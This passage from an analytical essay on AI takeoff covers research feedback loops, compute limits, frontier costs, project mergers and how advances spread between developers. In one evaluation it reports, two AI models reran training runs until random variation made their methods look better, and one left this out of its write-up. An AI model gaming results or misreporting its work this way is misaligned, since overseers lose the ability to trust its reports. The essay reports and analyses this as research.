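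Of the three AIs, only the American one is on humanity's side. The influence diagram cannot represent a mix of aligned and misaligned AIs, as its makers acknowledge. Yet the author thinks such a mix is one of the main effects of having close rivals, since more companies at the frontier means a greater variety of powerful AIs. He also expects close rivals to race harder and to sell their best models sooner because they need the money. In the story, one of these models contributes to the deaths of four hospital patients, which makes the public and the government more willing to act when Agent-4's misalignment is discovered. The number of projects therefore affects both adoption and coordination, even though the takeoff is fast throughout.

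Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found the rapid upheaval and the treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything".

The effect of the extra rivals is hard to isolate, because the author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. Despite these changes, the scenario ended much like one of the endings of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has no close American rival. This surprised the author, who had tried other endings and run into problems with them. He didn't know whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination.

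## How far AI speeds up AI research, and for whom

In most of these scenarios, AI helps build better AI. The scenarios differ in how strong this research feedback loop is and whether only one project has it.

### When the loop accelerates

AI can speed up research without causing an explosion, because improvements also get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software quality is how much AI work each chip can do, so doubling it doubles the research the AIs do each month. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

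If *r* is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research as the last, but twice as much AI labor is available to do it, so it takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research with twice as much labor, so it takes twice as long. If *C* is total research and *S* is software quality, then *S* = *C*^*r* and d*C*/d*t* = *S*, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

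| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.8 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, all ten take more than three years, even though progress accelerates throughout. If the first doubling takes two weeks, all ten take about three months. So we also need to know how long the first doubling takes.

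Tom Davidson once roughly estimated how quickly AI could double software quality. If 20,000 researchers double it every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed it would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI could do all the research. A developer that had just trained such an AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the chips it had used for training. The copies would finish the doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month. But the number of copies depends on how much computing power the training took. If training took one ten-thousandth as much and each copy needed the same computing power to run, there would be only 10,000 copies, and the doubling would take 400 years.

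In 2025, Forethought, where Davidson now works, simulated a software-driven explosion on fixed hardware. Davidson and his co-author assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2, and assumed that returns would fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Their range for *r* spans 1, so their evidence didn't settle whether progress would keep accelerating. Even with *r* below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because full automation would give it a large initial boost.

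### Whether computing power holds it back

Davidson's 100 million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, because developers usually test an idea by training a model with it. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the time experiments take to run was the main limit on how much automation could speed up progress.

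In *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of how AI is changing its research, OpenAI also calls computing power a "gating factor". In August, it restricted its new Astra model to more secure research systems. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but a rise in work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips.

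How much this slows the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a parameter, ρ (rho). If labor and chips are equally important at the start and the number of chips stays fixed, research speed is (½*L*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where *L* is research labor relative to today. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L*. Davidson used ρ = −0.5 in his 2023 takeoff model because it fitted the economic settings he considered most similar.

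| Rise in research labor | Research speed if ρ = −0.5 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 3.3 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1,000-fold | 3.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | 32 times | Unlimited |

The three columns show similar speed-ups for a tenfold rise in labor but very different ones for a thousandfold rise. Researchers could therefore observe a twofold or threefold speed-up without learning whether it is close to the limit. Even in the most favorable column, fixed computing power makes explosive growth harder. If doubling AI labor speeds up research by only 41%, *r* has to be above 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate.

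One reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new method trains the same model with half the computation, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. The AI Futures Model separates coding from "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Faster coding helps less and less when experiments are held up by a shortage of chips, but better taste lets researchers learn more from each experiment. In that model, an explosion without additional chips requires AI's taste to improve quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

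There may be a limit to how much taste can help. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models agents that pick the best available idea some of the time and otherwise pick at random, with every test taking the same time. In this model, an agent that picks the best idea 90% of the time can find good ideas at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. The advantage is 4.8 times if one idea in ten is good and 1.7 times if half are.

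In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where each test was 100 times quicker. Slow tests may therefore limit how much AI can speed up laboratory science and factories. This is a weaker objection to an explosion in AI software, since much of AI research is digital and researchers can try many ideas on small models first. In the model, a more intelligent agent also can't invent a quicker test. The ninefold limit depends on how often the weaker agent is assumed to pick the best idea. If it did so only 1% of the time, the limit would be 90-fold.

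### Whether an early takeoff would be a fast one

Davidson's 2023 model ranks AIs by effective compute, the computation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He thought AI able to do all human cognitive tasks might need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. In the model, investors spend more as AI becomes more impressive, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips.

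Effective compute grows about tenfold a year in the early part of his forecast. At that rate, without help from AI, a tenfold gap would take one year to cross, a 10,000-fold gap four years, and a billionfold gap nine. His forecast of about three years therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap. The model's central date for human-level AI was 2043, 15 years after OpenAI's current target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

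Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* notes a trade-off between an early takeoff and a fast one. If the amount of training needed for human-level AI is fixed, a faster takeoff means human-level AI arrives later, because weaker AIs have done less to speed up research beforehand. But nobody knows how much training is needed, and this uncertainty can reverse the pattern.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and tenfold every six months after that. Takeoff here means the time from 20% to 100%.

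| Tenfold increases needed for human-level AI | Of these, needed after the 20% point | Human-level AI arrives after | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 2 | 9 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 2 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 years | 6 months |

For a given total, the faster takeoff comes later, as Davidson says. But if all four rows are equally likely, the correlation between arrival time and takeoff length is about 0.5. Early arrival tends to go with a short takeoff because the last part of the path is shorter when the whole path is shorter. If the last part took either two or four tenfold increases regardless of the total, the correlation would be about −0.2.

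A correlation in such a simulation therefore depends heavily on which parameters its makers vary together. In the AI Futures Model, some factors make takeoff both earlier and faster. If AI's research taste improves quickly, for example, full automation arrives sooner and the stages after it are shorter. Growth in computing power also slows down in the model, so a project that automates research late gets less help from new hardware. Davidson's trade-off works in the opposite direction. Forethought's simulations can't show which effect is stronger, because they begin when AI has already automated AI research.

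### What AI can do on its own

In 2026 tests, AI could do much of the work in AI research but couldn't yet replace the researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which models had to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

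Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for the slowdown the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier ones it could see. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all of this work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

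Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. So part of the difficulty was making the idea work, not just having it. This is only one technique, though, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

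In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues describe two case studies. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

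These results are evidence against a loop that already runs without people. They don't show that AI has little effect on research, because a good assistant can speed up a project it couldn't have carried out alone. If AI does half of the work in negligible time, research goes twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of the work. Unless all the work is automated, the remaining human work limits the speed-up, however good AI becomes at everything else.

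### What developers measure

Work at the leading AI developers has changed greatly, by their own figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025.

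An eightfold rise in code doesn't imply an eightfold rise in progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output of useful code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One reader's example of the second possibility is that a team can use AI to test many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

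By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output for each day of human work, but the figure measures the agents' running time, not their output. Even if an hour of agent time were as useful as an hour of human time, total labor would be only 4.1 times what humans alone supplied. With chips fixed, the formula used earlier would then give a speed-up of 1.8 times if ρ = −0.5 and 2 times if ρ = 0.

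OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. This was partly because they had many more chips, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

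OpenAI's November figures were just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Tracking such ratings would help show whether human work is disappearing across all tasks or becoming concentrated in a few that AI can't do.

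The most direct evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the nonprofit access to internal data. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

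If progress doubled in speed and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone would have made it a little more than 1.5 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. The absence of visible bottlenecks is only weak support for expecting an explosion, because a feedback loop that could never exceed four times its original speed might look much the same at twice its original speed as one with no such limit.

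Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

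Cotra also writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. We can't tell from a single doubling in speed whether it will compound. If progress stays at twice its old speed, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if the speed also doubles every six months from there, they will bring 15 years' worth. To distinguish these cases, METR would need to repeat its measurement and check whether the speed had risen again by more than extra chips and staff could explain.

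### Who gets the speed-up

In the toy model of leader and follower, AI sped up research equally for both. Suppose instead that AI doubles the pace of the leader's research and leaves the follower's unchanged. The leader starts six months ahead, measured in progress at the old speed. The table shows where each stands a year later if neither copies anything from the other.

| What the follower can use | Follower's research speed | Capability gap | Time lead |
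|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal | 1.5 | 18 months |
| A weaker or older model | 1.5 times | 1 | 8 months |
| The same model | 2 times | 0.5 | 3 months |

The leader's research is equally fast in all three rows, but the leader's time lead triples if the AI is private and halves if the follower can use it too. A measurement taken inside one company, like METR's, can't show which row applies because it leaves out the follower's speed. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's figures, which include no controlled comparison with competitors.

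Much of the evidence fits the third row better than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the tools their own researchers use, Codex and Claude Code respectively. Both companies have also reported large changes in their own research within a few months of each other, which wouldn't happen if only one of them had learned to use AI this way.

However, as The Rundown AI points out, neither company has to wait for a public release to use its own models. Developers may also learn things about using AI for research that outsiders can't buy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could still learn something useful from the redacted material, but it doesn't prove a large private advantage, because companies have many reasons to keep secrets.

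Price also affects who can benefit. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each researcher in the top tenth. Udinmwen reports a peak of $23,000 a day. A large developer can afford this, but few universities or small companies could afford it for a whole research staff. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the company itself probably pays less than an outsider would for the same work.

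The 2026 evidence therefore fits a speed-up shared by a few rich developers, each with some extra advantage from its own methods and unreleased models. It doesn't show one project pulling away from the others. Small developers and academic researchers are probably falling further behind the leaders, even when they can use the same models.

This could change if the loop accelerates, because advances would have less time to spread. The table of doubling times shows how the leader could pull away even if it sells everything it builds. Suppose it releases each model three months after first using it internally. With *r* = 2, its internal software would be about 1.5 times as good as what its customers have at the end of the first doubling, and 3.3 times as good at the end of the fifth. With *r* = 1, it would stay 1.4 times as good.

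## How many projects can stay at the frontier

Only a few developers can afford to use AI in their research on this scale, and their number could fall further. To stay at the frontier, a project needs chips, electricity, skilled staff and enough money to keep paying for them.

### What a place at the frontier costs

People most often quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

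Developing a model costs much more than its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. A newcomer with $500 million could have paid for the final runs, but not for the research needed to decide what to train.

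A follower might avoid some of that work by learning from the leaders. If so, it should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. The Chinese company MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent about 23% on final runs compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai, another Chinese company, spent only 12%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error ranges are wide.

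Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. The largest data center now operating, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin by 2028.

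Developers can rent computing power instead of building their own data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. But Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it can't cancel 70% of them. Few startups could convince a computing provider that they will pay bills of that size.

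Staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Top researchers are so scarce that Mark Zuckerberg personally tried to recruit some of them for Meta. As AI takes over more of the research, a developer will be able to replace some of these people with AI running on more chips. That would help a rich newcomer and hurt a small team whose main advantage is its talent.

AI companies increasingly use revenue to pay for their next models. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they depend more on other businesses, investors or the state.

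A major government could keep a loss-making project at the frontier if it could get the chips. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, a little over 1% of the world's military spending.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column is based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100 equivalents in operation.

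| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 38% of the total. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta are in both groups. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter at the frontier mostly because they rent computing power to others, and they could affect the number of projects by choosing whom to supply.

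Computing power can also move between rivals without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Based on the figures in the table, moving these to Anthropic would halve SpaceXAI's computing power and raise Anthropic's by a quarter.

Two or three developers have the best models, though the number depends on the cutoff. OpenAI and Google nearly tied on Epoch AI's capability index in spring 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) placed Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents, but still competitive, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Counting every developer within about eight points of the top of the index would also include those with the best open-weight models, some of which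 have far less computing power.

### Few projects without speed, many with it

The number of projects that can cover their costs from income depends on how fast those costs grow compared with income. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on frontier AI, and half of that is left after the cost of running the models. If each project must spend $20 billion a year on development, the market can support five equal projects. If development costs then double each year while the money available grows by 50% each year, it can support only two after three years. If costs instead quadruple each year and the money available grows fivefold each year, it can support nearly ten after three years. Neither result requires a particular rate of technical progress.

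The calculation treats the cost of staying at the frontier as fixed by technology, but it depends partly on how much rivals spend. When the market grows, the leaders can spend the extra money on larger experiments, raising the cost so much that no other project can afford to keep up.

A shortage of chips could shrink the frontier to two projects and slow them down at the same time, by limiting growth in their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply of chips. For the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have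 to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Cheap progress, by contrast, lets more projects reach a fixed level. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That is the price of using AI, but training also becomes more affordable. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though one developer can make several of them.

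In a takeoff, the capability that matters may be automating AI research. Suppose an AI that can do this initially costs $10 billion to develop, and better algorithms cut that cost by two-thirds each year. After three months it would still cost $7.6 billion, so few new projects could afford it. If research sped up tenfold and costs fell ten times as fast, it would cost about $640 million after three months. A takeoff with faster research could therefore have more contenders than an equally long one with slower research, but only if newcomers could get the new algorithms.

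### Whether more rivals make progress faster

Rivals may also affect speed. In a standard economic model of contests, several identical projects compete for a $100 billion prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending.

| Number of projects | Spending by each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion |
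| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion |

Going from two projects to five raises total spending by 60% but cuts each project's spending by 36%. If the projects learn from one another, the extra total spending should make progress faster. If they keep everything secret, the frontier moves only as fast as the best single project, and each project now has less to spend. Whether adding projects speeds up progress therefore depends on how much they learn from one another.

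Competition seems to be raising investment. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Competition also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to strengthen the research feedback loop, in which AI is used to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company says in its stock-market filing that this is central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do it.

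Only part of any extra spending becomes extra computing power, because rivals bid for the same chips. By May 2026, the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity worldwide now grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when the industry had much less money.

### One national or Western project

A government could replace several companies with one project at any takeoff speed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats this possibility separately from the question of whether AI would become concentrated by default. A government might merge projects because it saw a takeoff coming, as Bostrom expected, or for ordinary military reasons.

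The clearest argument for a merger is that it would pool computing power. At the end of 2025, the five American developers together had about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling every year, so the increase from a merger would have equaled about 11 months of its growth. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers. If the others did too, and the merged project used everything for research, it would have had seven times OpenAI's research computing, equal to about 17 months of growth at the same rate, but it would have lost the revenue that helps to pay for the chips.

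Either gain would happen only once. A merged project with 38% of the world's computing power could raise its share at most 2.6-fold, and further growth would depend on the supply of new chips.

A merger would also reduce duplicated work. Suppose each of the five spends 90% of its research computing on exploration, and half of that exploration repeats what the other four are doing. Doing the repeated work only once would free 36% of their combined research computing. Some of the repetition is useful, though, because an independent team can catch another team's mistake or succeed with an idea that the other team gave up on.

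Supporters can also argue that a merged project would have more time to be careful. OpenAI has close American rivals, but the nearest rival to a merged American project would probably be Chinese and about seven months behind. The merger would immediately increase the lead over the next project, without any improvement in the AI. The merged project could use that time for safety work, or go faster and try to extend the lead.

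The strongest objection to having only one frontier project is that it concentrates power. Its leaders would have no domestic competitor to expose what they were doing, and customers who distrusted them could not go elsewhere. If the project's AI turned out to be misaligned, there might be no independently built AI of similar ability to help people stop it. Competing companies provide some protection against both dangers, but they also have more reason to rush.

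A merger might not preserve the lead either. China's government could respond by merging its own projects and pooling their computing power. A single project would be easier to guard than five, but a successful thief would get everything at once. Combining five companies with different software, chips and managers could also take a long time. If this delayed research by more than 11 months, the delay would probably outweigh the time saved by pooling chips. In a takeoff lasting less than a year, governments would have to merge the projects beforehand to benefit much.

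Adding other Western countries would do little to increase the project's computing power at first, since the five largest owners of computing power are all American. It could give the project more secure access to chipmaking equipment and make it answerable to more than one government. But getting those governments to agree would take longer, which is a serious drawback if takeoff is fast.

Much of the case for merging projects depends on how far computing power determines who wins. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, lists this among the main uncertainties. It also leaves open how much computing power a country would need to reach the most important levels of AI capability. If the requirement is low, a merged project could have most of the world's chips and still face several rivals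 with enough to reach those levels.

### What the count adds to compute shares

The number of projects helps somewhat to predict the capability gap, even when we know how much computing power each project has. Suppose several projects have equal computing power and differ only by luck, which follows a bell curve. The average gap between the best and second-best projects is 1.13 standard deviations with two projects, 0.67 with five, and 0.54 with ten. Adding equal contenders therefore makes it less likely that one will be far ahead. But if the standard deviation of luck doubled, the average gap with ten projects would be almost as large as it was with two.

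The number of weak projects is much less informative than the number of strong ones. Fifty companies, each with a thousandth of the leader's computing power, would hardly change the expected gap between the top projects unless they could get good results with very little compute. A forecaster who already knows each project's share of compute can see how many are near the leader, so the total count is mostly redundant.

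The shares are only a rough guide to capability, because projects use their chips differently. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, according to Epoch AI, although its developer, SpaceXAI, had the least computing power of the five. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

Z.ai reported spending $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, not counting hardware it owned. That was about a 23rd of OpenAI's 2024 figure. If capability depended only on computing power, and the leaders' computing power quadrupled every year, Z.ai would have been more than two years behind. But by October 2026, its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks and six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Z.ai may have increased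 its budget since 2025, but the leaders have increased theirs too. Most of the difference between the expected and actual gaps probably comes from something other than chips, such as what Z.ai could learn from its rivals.

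## How quickly advances pass between developers

Learning from rivals matters most to developers with little computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how such companies could still compete. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on text that the leaders' models produce. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead. Copying can help them catch up, but the leaders copy too, so it narrows the gap only if they gain more from it than the leaders do.

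### How advances spread

Rivals can all read a published paper on the same day, but they still have to make the method work. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper behind the training technique but only partly reproduced it. As AI gets better at this kind of engineering, the spread of published advances should speed up roughly as much as research does. Leading developers can prevent that by not publishing. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was already describing frontier work as "closed-door research".

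When a developer releases a model's weights, its trained parameters, anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model, though the weights alone don't reveal how to build the next one. The Beijing company Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so open releases mostly spread the followers' advances, both to other followers and to the leaders. This can narrow the gaps between followers without bringing any of them closer to the leaders. How quickly advances spread this way depends on company policy, which faster research wouldn't necessarily change. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed models.

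A developer can train its model on a rival's outputs, which people loosely call distillation, without having the rival's weights or knowing its methods. It asks the rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

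The data needed to distill a model is cheap. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $4.50 per million output tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $450,000. Even at ten times the price, they would cost a small fraction of what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year.

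Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. The follower's model still needs to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation should keep pace with research as long as the leader sells its newest model, because rivals can start learning from each improvement immediately. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation.

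Staff who join a rival can bring unpublished knowledge, but faster research wouldn't make changing jobs any quicker. If a researcher needs three months to resign, move and start work, her knowledge is three months old when she arrives. If research ran ten times faster, she would miss as much progress in those three months as now takes two and a half years. Staff moves also don't clearly favor followers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

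A rival can also find an idea independently, which is easier once someone has shown that it works. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth as much training computation as o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, despite limited public information. AI would speed up rediscovery as much as it speeds up the follower's own research. But the follower also has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile.

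Stealing a model's weights could close the capability gap in one step, provided the thief had the chips to run the model. Stolen training methods would take longer to use but would also help the thief build later models. Both kinds of theft depend on spies, security mistakes or disloyal employees, and Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common as research sped up. If he is right, the number of thefts would depend largely on how long takeoff lasts. If a serious theft happened at random about once a year, there would be a 78% chance of none during a three-month takeoff, but only a 5% chance of none during a three-year one. A slow takeoff would then tend to have more close competitors because thieves and recruiters had more time.

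In the earlier toy leader-follower model, *a* would be near zero for staff moves, leaks and theft, and closer to one for distillation and rediscovery. So as research speeds up, a growing share of catch-up should come from distillation and rediscovery. A leader can hinder distillation by refusing to sell its best model, but it can't stop rivals from doing their own research.

### How far behind the followers are

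Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough idea of the delay between the leading companies. The table lists models that took the lead and how long it took another company to release one that scored at least as high.

| Model | Released | Matched by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
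| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 days |

The delays haven't kept falling. Google still hadn't matched GPT-5.4 Pro by 28 May, 84 days after its release. The scores are also so close that some of these lead changes may not be real. If training a model takes about three months, a company can't copy a rival's new model in two weeks, so the companies must have been making similar advances at the same time. The short delays therefore don't show that advances pass quickly between developers.

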